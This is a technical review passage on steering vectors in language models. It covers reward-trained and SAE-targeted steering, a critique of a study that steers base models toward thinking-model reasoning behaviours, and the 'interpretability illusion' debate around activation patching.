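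Optimisation favours anything that raises the reward, even a change as simple as a better opening word. No later layer can process a vector trained at Qwen's last layer, so it mostly acts as a fixed bias towards certain tokens. Such a vector still raised accuracy to 29.4%, and its largest effect was to make answers begin with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, the unsteered model gained 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

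The vectors sometimes also worked in related models. Vectors trained at every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain that version got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### SAE-Targeted Steering

An SAE can also help find a steering vector that isn't taken from its dictionary. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use an SAE to measure what a steered model generates. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), needs no gradient through the language model.

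To measure a vector's effect, they steer the model with it while the model writes many short texts. They then feed those texts back through the model and record the average activation $z$ of every SAE feature. The effect is the difference from texts written without steering:

$$q = \mathbb{E}_{steered}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{unsteered}[z]$$

A feature's own decoder direction can fail this test. One feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction mainly increased the activation of features for the digits of years, which usually come next.

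Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, all decoder directions from a larger SAE, and fitted a linear map that predicts the effect of any vector $v$:

$$\hat{q} = vM + b$$

Column $M_j$ describes how feature $j$ responds to each coordinate of $v$. Among vectors of a given length, the one along $M_j$ therefore has the largest predicted effect on feature $j$. The term $b$ is a change that the map predicts for every steering vector, mostly in features that are active on a large share of all text. To target feature $j$, they use

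$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

and rescale it to length 1. The subtraction is meant to cancel the general effects of steering.

The formula contains no explicit penalty for side effects on other features, but Chalnev and colleagues think the data penalise them indirectly. They added each of the 50,000 vectors at the strength that raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.5. A vector with strong side effects causes that increase at a lower strength, so its measured effect on the target is smaller. Using the pseudoinverse of $M$ to solve for a vector that changes only feature $j$ did much worse, with an average score of 0.120 compared with 0.360 for SAE-TS, probably because it relies on directions where $M$ is small and poorly estimated.

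The tests covered nine targets, such as weddings, anger and writing in French. A judge model rated how well each text met the target and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two ratings, each scaled between 0 and 1. Soo, Chen and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added their own method, FGAA, in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025).

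| Method | Gemma-2-2B, Chalnev | Gemma-2-9B, Chalnev | Gemma-2-2B, Soo | Gemma-2-9B, Soo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | 0.129 | 0.218 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Difference of means | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | – | – | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The clearest case is the London feature on the smaller model. Steering with its decoder direction scored 0.006, and even strong steering didn't make the model mention London. SAE-TS targeted the same feature and scored 0.538. The feature was therefore good for recognising the desired output, even though steering with its decoder direction worked poorly.

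SAE-TS's average lead is less certain. On Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means beat it on four of the nine targets and tied with it on another. The judge may also have inflated SAE-TS's scores. Steering with the subtracted term alone, $-Mb$, raised coherence ratings above those of unsteered text and produced more proper nouns. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may have given higher ratings because of the names rather than better writing.

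FGAA reuses the linear map but targets several features at once. It compares average SAE activations on texts with and without the desired behaviour, discards features that are active on more than 1% of tokens or respond most strongly to the start of a text, and keeps those with the largest differences. It then uses the map to find a vector that should produce this combination. FGAA scored best on eight of nine targets with Gemma-2-2B, but on only four with Gemma-2-9B. Soo and colleagues searched for the best number of features, a setting the other methods didn't have, so FGAA's lead may be partly due to extra tuning.

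### Data, layers and strength

An optimised vector usually takes more work to produce than a difference of means because it needs examples of what the model should write. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* notes that labelling whether a prompt contains a concept takes much less work than writing a whole completion. Training with a reward avoids the need for completions but takes more computation. Sinii and colleagues generated 2,048 solutions in each training step, 16 for each of 128 problems.

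Training a single vector can be quick, as with RePS, which took 5–8 minutes per concept. Finding good settings for all the methods and models in the RePS study, however, took about 1,000 runs. Most of the work in SAE-TS comes at the start, since the same map works for every feature in the SAE. A different layer needs a new map and new measurements.

The best layer varies with the task and is hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues found that, in the same model, layer 14 worked best for imitating the random network and layer 25 for counting letters. Neighbouring layers can also differ greatly. Reward-trained vectors at layers 22 and 25 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 35.5% and 38.2%, but those at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%. Sinii and colleagues trace this to the way layer 25 normalises its input.

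Models with larger activations need longer steering vectors, so the learning rate has to suit the model. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* uses learning rates that differ by a factor of 50 for two speech models. An optimised vector can still damage the model if it is applied too strongly. On Gemma-2-2B, Soo and colleagues found that SAE-TS and FGAA preserved scores on general-knowledge questions up to a strength of about 50, but the scores fell sharply between 50 and 150. Difference-of-means vectors and single SAE features showed the same pattern, so better targeting didn't noticeably extend the range of safe strengths.

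### Different vectors with the same effect

Several vectors can minimise the same loss. With $y = a + 5b$, adding $(1, 5)$ raises the output by 26, and so does adding $(6, 4)$. Their difference, $(5, -1)$, has no effect on the output. In general, if $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so to first order, $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude from this that a vector's effect on behaviour can't show that it is the unique direction for a concept. For their argument to hold on many prompts, the same $v_0$ must have no effect on any of them, which is a stronger condition than having no effect on one.

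The starting point partly determines which vector we get. In the linear example, plain gradient descent from zero moves only along $(1, 5)$, so it finds the shortest vector for any given effect. If $v$ starts at a random value, its component along $(5, -1)$ never changes, because the gradient in that direction is zero. Two runs could then end with different vectors and the same loss. A limit on length reduces this variation, because length used on directions that have no effect leaves less for those that do.

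Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They took difference-of-means vectors for traits such as formality and politeness in two language models and added random perpendicular vectors of length 1. This changed the measured trait by only about 0.12–0.13 standard deviations on average, but a random vector of length 1 may be too short to matter. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, they also found that the difference of means and the direction of greatest variance gave similar results, despite a cosine similarity of −0.54. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent, but it could also mean that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

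The evidence from vectors trained for their effects is mixed, so some behaviours may have many good steering directions and others only a few. Sinii and colleagues cite a 2024 forum post whose author found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors for making a model write code. In their own experiments, they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, forcing them to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither matched the original's accuracy.

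## Reasoning behaviours found by an autoencoder and induced by optimised vectors

The study by Venhoff and colleagues is the fullest example of using an SAE to find behaviours and then optimising vectors to induce them. They asked what language models learn when they are trained to reason. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, and a *thinking model* is a base model trained further so that it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The study used the optimised vectors mentioned earlier, one for each behaviour the SAE had found, such as checking a result or recalling a formula. Venhoff and colleagues added these vectors to the base model while it solved mathematics problems, and they call the steered model a *hybrid model*. If it does as well as the thinking model, they argue, the base model could already carry out these behaviours, and the further training mainly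 taught it when to use them.

They measure success by the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{hybrid} - A_{base}}{A_{thinking} - A_{base}}$$

The study has two versions with quite different results. In the October 2025 version, steering recovered up to 91% of the gap. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Venhoff and colleagues recovered about 76% for thinking models trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers, but only 11% for models trained by *distillation*, which teaches a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

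### Sorting sentences into behaviours

For the October version, thinking models answered 12,102 exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Venhoff and colleagues split the text into 430,122 sentences and trained their small SAEs on each sentence's average activations. They allowed three active features per sentence, assuming that a sentence rarely does more than three things.

Venhoff and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes at six layers of each thinking model. For every feature, OpenAI's o4-mini read 100 of the sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 others from the same category, then wrote a title and description. GPT-4.1-mini scored each set of categories on whether the model could sort sentences correctly using the descriptions, how well the sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. The researchers then chose a layer and dictionary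 size at which the average score had begun to level off. The chosen dictionary had 10 features for the thinking model QwQ-32B and 5 for a distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B. One category in the distilled Llama-3.1-8B was "Verifying Intermediate Steps", with the example "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?"

Not every category is a way of reasoning. The 2026 list for QwQ-32B includes applying legal rules to facts, which is partly a subject. It also includes speculating about answer choices, where the model guesses at options missing from the question, and this probably reflects how the questions were presented more than how the model reasons. We would expect both categories from a small dictionary trained to explain variance, because sentences about law differ from sentences of arithmetic in many ways besides their function. The scoring would not remove such categories, since they are easy to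 describe and clearly distinct.

The category titles also need some caution. In October, QwQ-32B had a category called "Planning Next Steps" whose example was "Let me think again." The 2026 list puts almost the same sentence under meta-cognitive check-ins, a category whose description excludes concrete plans.

### Training the vectors

In October, Venhoff and colleagues trained a vector in the base model for each category. They took the 8,192 sentences that activated the category's feature most strongly and kept the 2,048 to which the base model assigned the lowest probability, given the preceding text. They used the one-shot optimisation method described earlier, but with many examples. They added the vector at 37% of the model's depth and optimised it to minimise the cross-entropy on the thinking model's sentences. Training ran for at most 50 steps of six examples, so each vector used at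 most 300 examples.

Choosing improbable sentences makes sense because tokens that the base model already predicts contribute almost nothing to the gradient of this loss. However, a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its category, such as a style that the base model rarely uses or a number that it wouldn't have calculated. A single vector can easily learn a style, though not hundreds of different numbers.

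To account for style, Venhoff and colleagues also trained a *bias vector* on randomly chosen passages of reasoning. They kept it fixed while training the category vectors, so the category vectors had to learn only what the bias vector had not captured.

All the vectors reached a stable loss, but Venhoff and colleagues read too much into this when they take it as a sign that base models contain causal directions for these behaviours. As with the reward-trained vectors described earlier, the loss can fall simply because a vector makes a particular opening word more likely. A better test would be to steer the base model with the vector for checking results and count how often it then checks a result. The study mostly measures whether the final answers are right, which is only indirect evidence that a vector produces the behaviour it is labelled with.

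### How the hybrid model writes

The hybrid model needs both models at every token. In the October version, it works like this:

1. The thinking model processes the question and the answer so far.
2. The SAE, applied to the thinking model's activations, identifies the most active category.
3. The base model computes the next token with that category's vector added, at several strengths and over several ranges of earlier positions. Each setting gives a candidate token.
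4. The thinking model assigns a probability to each candidate, and the hybrid model writes the most probable one.

For the smaller base models, Venhoff and colleagues tried ten strengths and five ranges, or 50 settings per token. For Qwen2.5-32B, they tried six strengths and always added the vector at all positions.

The thinking model is therefore involved in every part of the method. It supplies the categories, the example sentences and the text for the bias vector, and it selects the vector and chooses among the candidates. The base model's weights stay the same, but not everything in the answer necessarily comes from the base model.

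### The October results

Venhoff and colleagues tested five pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. All the thinking models except QwQ-32B are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the accuracy of the base, hybrid and thinking models, in that order.

| Base model | Thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
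| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | 83.8 / 80.8 / 80.8% | 66.2 / 68.4 / 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 37.8 / 63.4 / 83.4% | 27.8 / 29.6 / 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 90.8 / 93.0 / 94.2% | 58.6 / 75.4 / 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 92.6 / 94.4 / 94.8% | 59.4 / 74.6 / 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6 / 94.8 / 96.4% | 63.4 / 84.4 / 86.4% |

The 91% comes from the bottom right of the table, where steering closed 21 points of a 23-point gap. It is the best of ten results, and the average is 49%. For Llama-3.1-8B, steering closed more than half the gap on GSM8K but only 3.5% on MATH500.

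Some of the high percentages rest on very few problems. Qwen2.5-32B and its distilled version differed by 2.2 points on GSM8K, which is 11 problems out of 500. The hybrid model solved nine more than the base model, and this counts as recovering 82% of the gap. The base scores also vary without any steering. The MATH500 column lists Qwen2.5-32B twice, at 59.4% and 63.4%, a difference of 20 problems, although Venhoff and colleagues describe the same prompt for all their tests.

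Part of the instability may come from how the answers were marked, which the October version doesn't specify. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, found two options in the released code. By default, GPT-4.1 compares the answer with the correct solution. The alternative is a program that extracts the final number. Nasvytis used the program to repeat the GSM8K test with the smallest pair of models, then wrote a more tolerant version that recognised more formats:

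| | October version | Original program | More tolerant program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Hybrid | 80.8% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| Thinking | 80.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% |

Changing how the program reads answers moved the base model's score by 12 points, and the hybrid model's by 8. A marking method that suits one model's format better than the other's can therefore create or hide a gain from steering. Nasvytis suspects that marking explains much of the difference from the published scores, but can't rule out a bug. The search over strengths may matter too. When Venhoff and colleagues used a narrower search for this pair, their own hybrid model scored 75.4% instead of 80.8%. The attempt is a weak test of the main claim in any case, because steering didn't help this pair on GSM8K in the original study either.

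### What the general vector does by itself

Most of the best result doesn't depend on the behaviours. Venhoff and colleagues ran three controls on Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B and kept the bias vector in each.

| MATH500 | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector alone | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and category vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
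| Full method | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The bias vector alone closed 58% of the gap. Steering with the right category vectors added 7.6 points, or 38 of the 500 problems, which is about a third of the gap. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so the category vectors seem to help in this setting, though by much less than the headline figure.

It is unclear what the bias vector contributes. Venhoff and colleagues used o4-mini to compare 500 pairs of answers written with and without it. The base model tended to write terse numbered steps, whereas with the bias vector it restated the problem, explained its reasons and checked intermediate results. They describe the difference as mainly one of style and structure. But checking intermediate results is one of the behaviours that the category vectors are supposed to induce, so the bias vector may already produce some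 of the reasoning. In that case, the controls understate how much reasoning steering can elicit from the base model. Alternatively, a better prompt might have had the same effect, since base models can be sensitive to how a question is presented. Comparing the bias vector with a prompt for explanations and checks would help to decide between these possibilities.

Venhoff and colleagues drew the random vectors with length 1, but their description of the training gives no such limit for the category vectors. A vector of length 1 may be too short to change anything, as with the random vectors of Venkatesh and Kurapath. The random vectors added only 0.4 points to the score of the bias vector alone, as we would expect if they did almost nothing. Unless the category vectors also had length 1, this control doesn't show that their direction matters more than their size.

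Choosing the category at random, which lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, is a more informative control because it uses the trained vectors. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the drop to timing, but the control changes which vector the hybrid model uses at a token, so it doesn't isolate timing. To do that, they would have to keep the categories the same and steer at other positions.

### How much comes from the thinking model

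Venhoff and colleagues stress that they steered only 12% of tokens in their best case. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a thinking model starts out as a copy of its base model and the two will often agree on the next token. If both always write their most probable token, replacing the base model's token with the thinking model's at every disagreement produces exactly the thinking model's answer. We would recover 100% of the gap, possibly by changing a small share of tokens, and learn nothing about what the base model can do. The 12% also counts only the tokens generated under steering. To produce each of these with Qwen2.5-32B, Venhoff and colleagues added the vector at every position.

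The hybrid model can't copy the thinking model this freely, since it has only a few vectors. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to produce the right tokens for hundreds of different problems, so the vectors must activate abilities in the base model. That is true of the vectors, but information also enters through the choices made at each token. For QwQ-32B on MATH500, there were 10 categories and 6 strengths, and the hybrid model steered about 98 tokens per problem. Those choices could carry up to

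$$98 \times \log_2(10 \times 6) \approx 579 \text{ bits}$$

per problem, without counting the choice of which tokens to steer. A three-digit answer needs about 10 bits. This is only an upper limit, and most settings will produce the same token. It does show that counting vectors can't rule out help from the thinking model.

That help could include correcting arithmetic, not just indicating when to calculate. About 21% of the steered tokens in this test were in the category "Numeric computations". If two steering strengths lead the base model to write different digits, the hybrid model keeps the digit to which the thinking model assigns the higher probability.

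There is some evidence that the choice among candidates matters. Venhoff and colleagues first tested the three smaller base models with a narrow range of settings, then with all 50. Accuracy rose in all six cases:

| Base model | GSM8K, narrow → wide | MATH500, narrow → wide |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75.4% → 80.8% | 64.8% → 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6% → 63.4% | 22.4% → 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.6% → 93.0% | 69.4% → 75.4% |

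Four of the six hybrid models did worse than their base models with the narrow search, but only one did with the wide search. The wide search may have helped by giving the thinking model more candidates to rank, by allowing weaker steering, or both. It included strengths down to 0.1, and stronger steering may have hurt performance.

In all ten tests, the strength that the hybrid models used most often was the lowest one available. This was 0.5 for Qwen2.5-32B, where it accounted for 68–88% of steered tokens, and 0.1 in the other tests, where it accounted for 40–70%. Perhaps the thinking model usually gave the highest probability to the candidate from the weakest steering, or perhaps all strengths often produced the same token and the program recorded the lowest. Either way, this also suggests that stronger steering made a useful difference on only a minority of the steered tokens.

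One experiment would separate the vectors' contribution from that of the thinking model's selection fairly well. The thinking model would rank the base model's own most probable tokens, without category vectors, at the same positions and with the same number of candidates. The vectors would be unnecessary if this also reached 84%, but would be adding something that selection can't if it stayed near 77%. The random-vector control partly tested this, but vectors that are too short give the thinking model nothing to choose between.

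### What changed in 2026

The 2026 version gives the thinking model a more limited role. Venhoff and colleagues now divide the difference between the two models into *mechanisms* (the category vectors) and *heuristics* (a classifier that determines when to use each vector). They call this *constructive model diffing* because they try to rebuild the difference from interpretable parts.

| | October 2025 | ICML 2026 |
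|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 5 | 9 |
| Training examples | Sentences that the base model finds improbable | Positions where the base and thinking model disagree |
| Steering strength | Several tried at each token, with the thinking model ranking the results | Set by a trained predictor |
| Gap recovered | Up to 91% | About 76% for RL, 11% for distillation |
| QwQ-32B on MATH500 | 91% | 14.3% |

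Training at disagreements uses the data more directly, since the base model would have written something else only at those places. If a predictor sets the steering strength, the thinking model also no longer needs to rank candidates, though it still determines when to steer and towards which behaviour.

Recovery fell from 91% to 14.3% for the same thinking model on the same benchmark. Choosing among candidates may have produced much of the October gain, which would explain the fall. But Venhoff and colleagues changed the training data and the way they set the strength at the same time, and recovery also depends on how the answers of both unsteered models are marked, so the two numbers can't show which change was responsible. They do show that recovery can depend as much on the method as on the models.

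The headline numbers also summarise different things. The 91% was the best of ten results, while 76% and 11% each describe a whole group of models. The eight October results for distilled models average 43%, so their recovery fell too.

More importantly, Venhoff and colleagues have reversed their conclusion about distillation. In October, they suggested that distillation may mainly teach a model when to use reasoning strategies it already has. In the 2026 version, they conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms and that only RL mostly teaches a model when to use old ones. QwQ-32B does not fit this neatly, because it was the October version's example of a model trained by RL, but its 14.3% is close to the average for distilled models. That figure would fit the new conclusion if QwQ-32B's training had also included a good deal of imitation. One of the nine models in the 2026 version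 does have mixed training.

Besides the recovery rates, Venhoff and colleagues support the distinction with a second finding, which they describe as independent. The category vectors reach a much lower loss when the categories come from models trained purely by RL. But the hybrid models use these same vectors, so we would expect poor recovery if the vectors for distilled models fit their training text badly. The two findings could also have a common cause. RL reinforces text that the model itself generated, whereas distillation trains it on another model's text, to which the base model may assign a lower probability from the start.

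The final loss alone doesn't show how much a steering vector helped. Suppose one vector lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.8 on text from an RL-trained model, and another lowers it from 2.5 to 2.0 on text from a distilled model. The first ends with a much lower loss, but the second reduces the loss by 0.5 rather than 0.2. We would need to compare each vector's improvement over the unsteered base model, preferably on examples not used for training.

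The low recovery for distilled models is also weaker evidence than the high recovery for RL-trained ones. A few fixed vectors may fail to reproduce a behaviour because the base model lacks the ability, or because eliciting it requires an intervention whose direction depends on the context.

The claim about RL has some support from work that doesn't use a thinking model while generating answers. Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector with rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only that vector added got most of the gain that full fine-tuning gave. The full fine-tuning was fairly light RL on a model already specialised in mathematics, so the comparison doesn't settle what happens in longer training.

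The 2026 controls again replace the category with a random one and the trained vectors with random vectors. A further control steers at random positions, which tests timing separately from the choice of category, as the October controls did not. If the full method does better than all of these, then both the trained vectors and the positions where the hybrid model uses them matter. But none of the controls uses another reasonable method of finding a direction for the same behaviour, so they can show that optimised vectors are better than arbitrary ones but not that optimisation was needed.

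### The missing comparison with the SAE's directions

Venhoff and colleagues optimised their vectors because they assumed that the SAE's own directions wouldn't have the desired effect, but neither version reports a test of this assumption. One could test it directly by steering the base model with the decoder direction for each category, choosing the strength as carefully as for the optimised vectors, and comparing accuracy.

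That test would be complicated because the SAE was trained on the thinking model rather than the base model, and usually at a different layer from the steering vector. For Qwen2.5-14B, the SAE was trained at layer 38 of 48, while a vector at 37% of the model's depth would be at about layer 18. A decoder direction from layer 38 could easily fail at layer 18 even if it were important at layer 38. For QwQ-32B, the two layers are much closer, at 27 and about 24 of 64.

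The other complication is that the decoder directions are almost parallel. Venhoff and colleagues had planned to check that the categories were distinct by using the cosine similarity between decoder directions. They found values near 1.0 for all their SAEs and asked a language model to judge the categories instead.

Near-parallel directions can still work well for sorting sentences. Suppose each decoder direction consists of a shared part $m$ and a part $u_i$ that is specific to its feature:

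$$d_i = \frac{m + r\,u_i}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad d_i\cdot d_k = \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

where $m$ and all the $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A cosine similarity of 0.99 corresponds to $r \approx 0.1$. The shared part probably represents what all the sentences have in common, such as the average activation, which the SAE has to reproduce for every sentence. The small specific parts then reproduce the differences between sentences, and the encoder can use those differences to sort them.

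Steering with $d_i$, however, would mostly add the shared direction $m$. With $r = 0.1$, only 1% of the squared length of $d_i$ is specific to its feature, so adding one unit of $u_i$ would also add ten units of $m$. Steering towards "check the result" and "do some arithmetic" would then have almost the same effect, and at high strengths both would mostly push the activation far along $m$. If these decoder directions failed in a steering test, the shared direction would be a simpler explanation than any general difference between explaining variance and causing behaviour.

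The part shared by all the decoder directions would also be easy to remove. If $\bar{d}$ is the average of these directions, then $d_i - \bar{d}$ contains none of the shared part. A fair comparison would use these centred directions, or a difference of means computed in the base model at the layer where the optimised vectors are added. Venhoff and colleagues already have the labelled sentences needed to compute the difference of means.

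The same problem affects tests of whether SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same categories, a question the 2026 version examines. If we match decoder directions by cosine similarity, a feature for arithmetic in one SAE will match a feature for legal rules in another at about 0.99, provided both contain the shared part. A high average similarity between seeds would therefore be weak evidence that the SAEs found the same categories. We could instead compare centred directions, or check how often two SAEs put the same sentences in the same category. The second test is closer to what the study needs, because the study uses the SAE only to label text.

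### A direction that works in only one of the two models

A related experiment in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that base models may represent something relevant to a reasoning behaviour without using it to produce that behaviour. The behaviour studied was *backtracking*, in which a model abandons its current approach and tries another. In the earlier *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding a backtracking vector to a thinking model made it backtrack more often, and subtracting the vector made it backtrack less often.

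Ward and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model answered 300 questions, and GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences in its answers. They then ran both models on these texts and computed a difference-of-means vector for each, subtracting the average activation over all sentences from the average over backtracking ones. They took the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, when the model had usually just started the preceding sentence. This made the vectors less likely to represent the word "Wait" itself. They also worked better than vectors taken from the backtracking sentence.

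They added each vector to each model at layer 10 and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm":

| | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the distilled model | More backtracking words | No backtracking |
| Vector from the base model | More backtracking words | No backtracking |

The vector from the base model worked about as well in the distilled model as the distilled model's own vector did. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far higher than unrelated directions would have in a space with 4,096 dimensions, though they are still 42 degrees apart. Some similarity is expected because both vectors come from the same text and the distilled model started with the base model's weights.

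To first order, the effect of adding a direction $v$ is about $\alpha J v$, and the two models have different Jacobians $J$. For the outputs connected with backtracking, $Jv$ is large in the distilled model and close to zero in the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave the later layers a new use for information that the base model already represented. An SAE trained on the base model might well find this direction, and its feature might reliably activate before the point where a thinking model would backtrack, but steering the base model with it would still not cause backtracking.

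The direction doesn't appear to work by promoting "wait" or "but" directly, because its component along these words' output directions is small or negative. It had a much larger effect than five other interventions, including random noise, the average activation and vectors for other reasoning steps. But noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, and the text seemed to remain coherent, so some of the model's response to the direction may be a general reaction to disturbed activations.

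It is unclear what the direction represents. It is present on a large share of ordinary tokens, and its strength doesn't track backtracking well. Ward and colleagues found that the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes didn't backtrack after it appeared. In a shorter account of the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they looked into whether it might represent uncertainty but got no clear result. They suspect it is one of several signals that together lead the model to backtrack.

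The result for the base model also depends on counting the words "wait" and "hmm". The researchers judged about 83% of the sentences found this way to be real backtracking, so the count is reasonably good at avoiding false alarms in the distilled model. It can't detect when a base model changes its approach without writing either word. The experiment also covers only one pair of models.

This seems to conflict with the October claim that base models can perform each reasoning behaviour when steered. The difference could come from the vectors. Ward and colleagues added a difference of means, whereas an optimised vector for the same behaviour could point in a different direction and change the base model's output in another way, for instance by directly making "Wait" more likely. The result fits the 2026 version better, since the thinking model here is distilled, and steering the base model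 recovered little for distilled models.

Ward and colleagues count words that usually accompany backtracking, while Venhoff and colleagues measure the accuracy of answers that a thinking model helped to write. Neither study measures whether a base model steered into writing "Wait" then finds its own mistake.

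## Does optimisation recover a cause or create one?

A steering vector trained to change a model's output may work through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. Gradient descent could find a direction that the model already relies on, but it could also find one that affects later layers even though activations never vary along it in ordinary text.

### A direction that works but carries nothing

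*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that even patching, which uses values the model produced, can have this problem. Its main example has two coordinates. The first, called *causally disconnected*, is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second, called *dormant*, is always 0 without intervention, but it determines the output, $y = x_2$. The output is therefore 0 whether or not the concept is present, unless someone intervenes.

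Now patch along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a case with the concept, $x' = (1, 0)$, into a case without it, $x = (-1, 0)$:

$$x_{new} = x + (v\cdot x' - v\cdot x)\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

Patching along the diagonal raises the output from 0 to 1 by changing the dormant coordinate, although the two prompts differ only in the disconnected one. The diagonal therefore only appears to carry the concept. Training would pick this direction because, for $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the patch changes the output by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees.

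The table shows how much three interventions on $x = (-1, 0)$ change the output:

| Direction | Add one unit | Patch from $x'$ | Ablate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected, $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant, $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whole activation | – | 0 | – |

A steering vector doesn't need the disconnected coordinate, because the experimenter chooses how much to add. Gradient descent would settle on the dormant direction, which steers perfectly but does nothing when patched. Patching, which swaps values between prompts, is a stricter test than steering because it has an effect only if the model's own activations differ along the direction. But the diagonal passes this test too, even though patching along it produces an activation, $(0, 1)$, that never occurs naturally.

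### The same thing in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying who received an object. Each sentence names two people, repeats the giver's name and stops just before the recipient's, so the model has to supply the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

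They looked for the position signal using *distributed alignment search* (DAS). DAS trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it makes the model answer as if one chosen variable had its value from the other prompt. They trained one direction inside the MLP and another in the residual stream, then tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. In the table, 100% in the middle column means the model, on average, no longer prefers the correct name.

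| What they patched | Preference for the correct name removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal. The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions can't affect the output. Most of the direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. Every dimension of the residual stream can affect some later layer, so for the direction found there, Makelov and colleagues instead removed the component that can't affect the three main name-copying heads. That made little difference.

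They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two parts of the model that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP doesn't need to have learned anything. When they replaced its weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

They also connect this to ROME, a fact-editing method that changes one MLP's weights so that a model completes, for example, a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". Earlier work had found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in the middle layers of GPT2-XL, ROME closely resembles an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention stops working without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

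### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept most of the measurements but reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them.

Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. They illustrate this with a small network from the original paper, with hidden activation $h = (x, 0, x)$ and output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The input reaches the output through $h_3$, so $(0, 0, 1)$ should count as faithful. Its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector retains only 20% of the effect.

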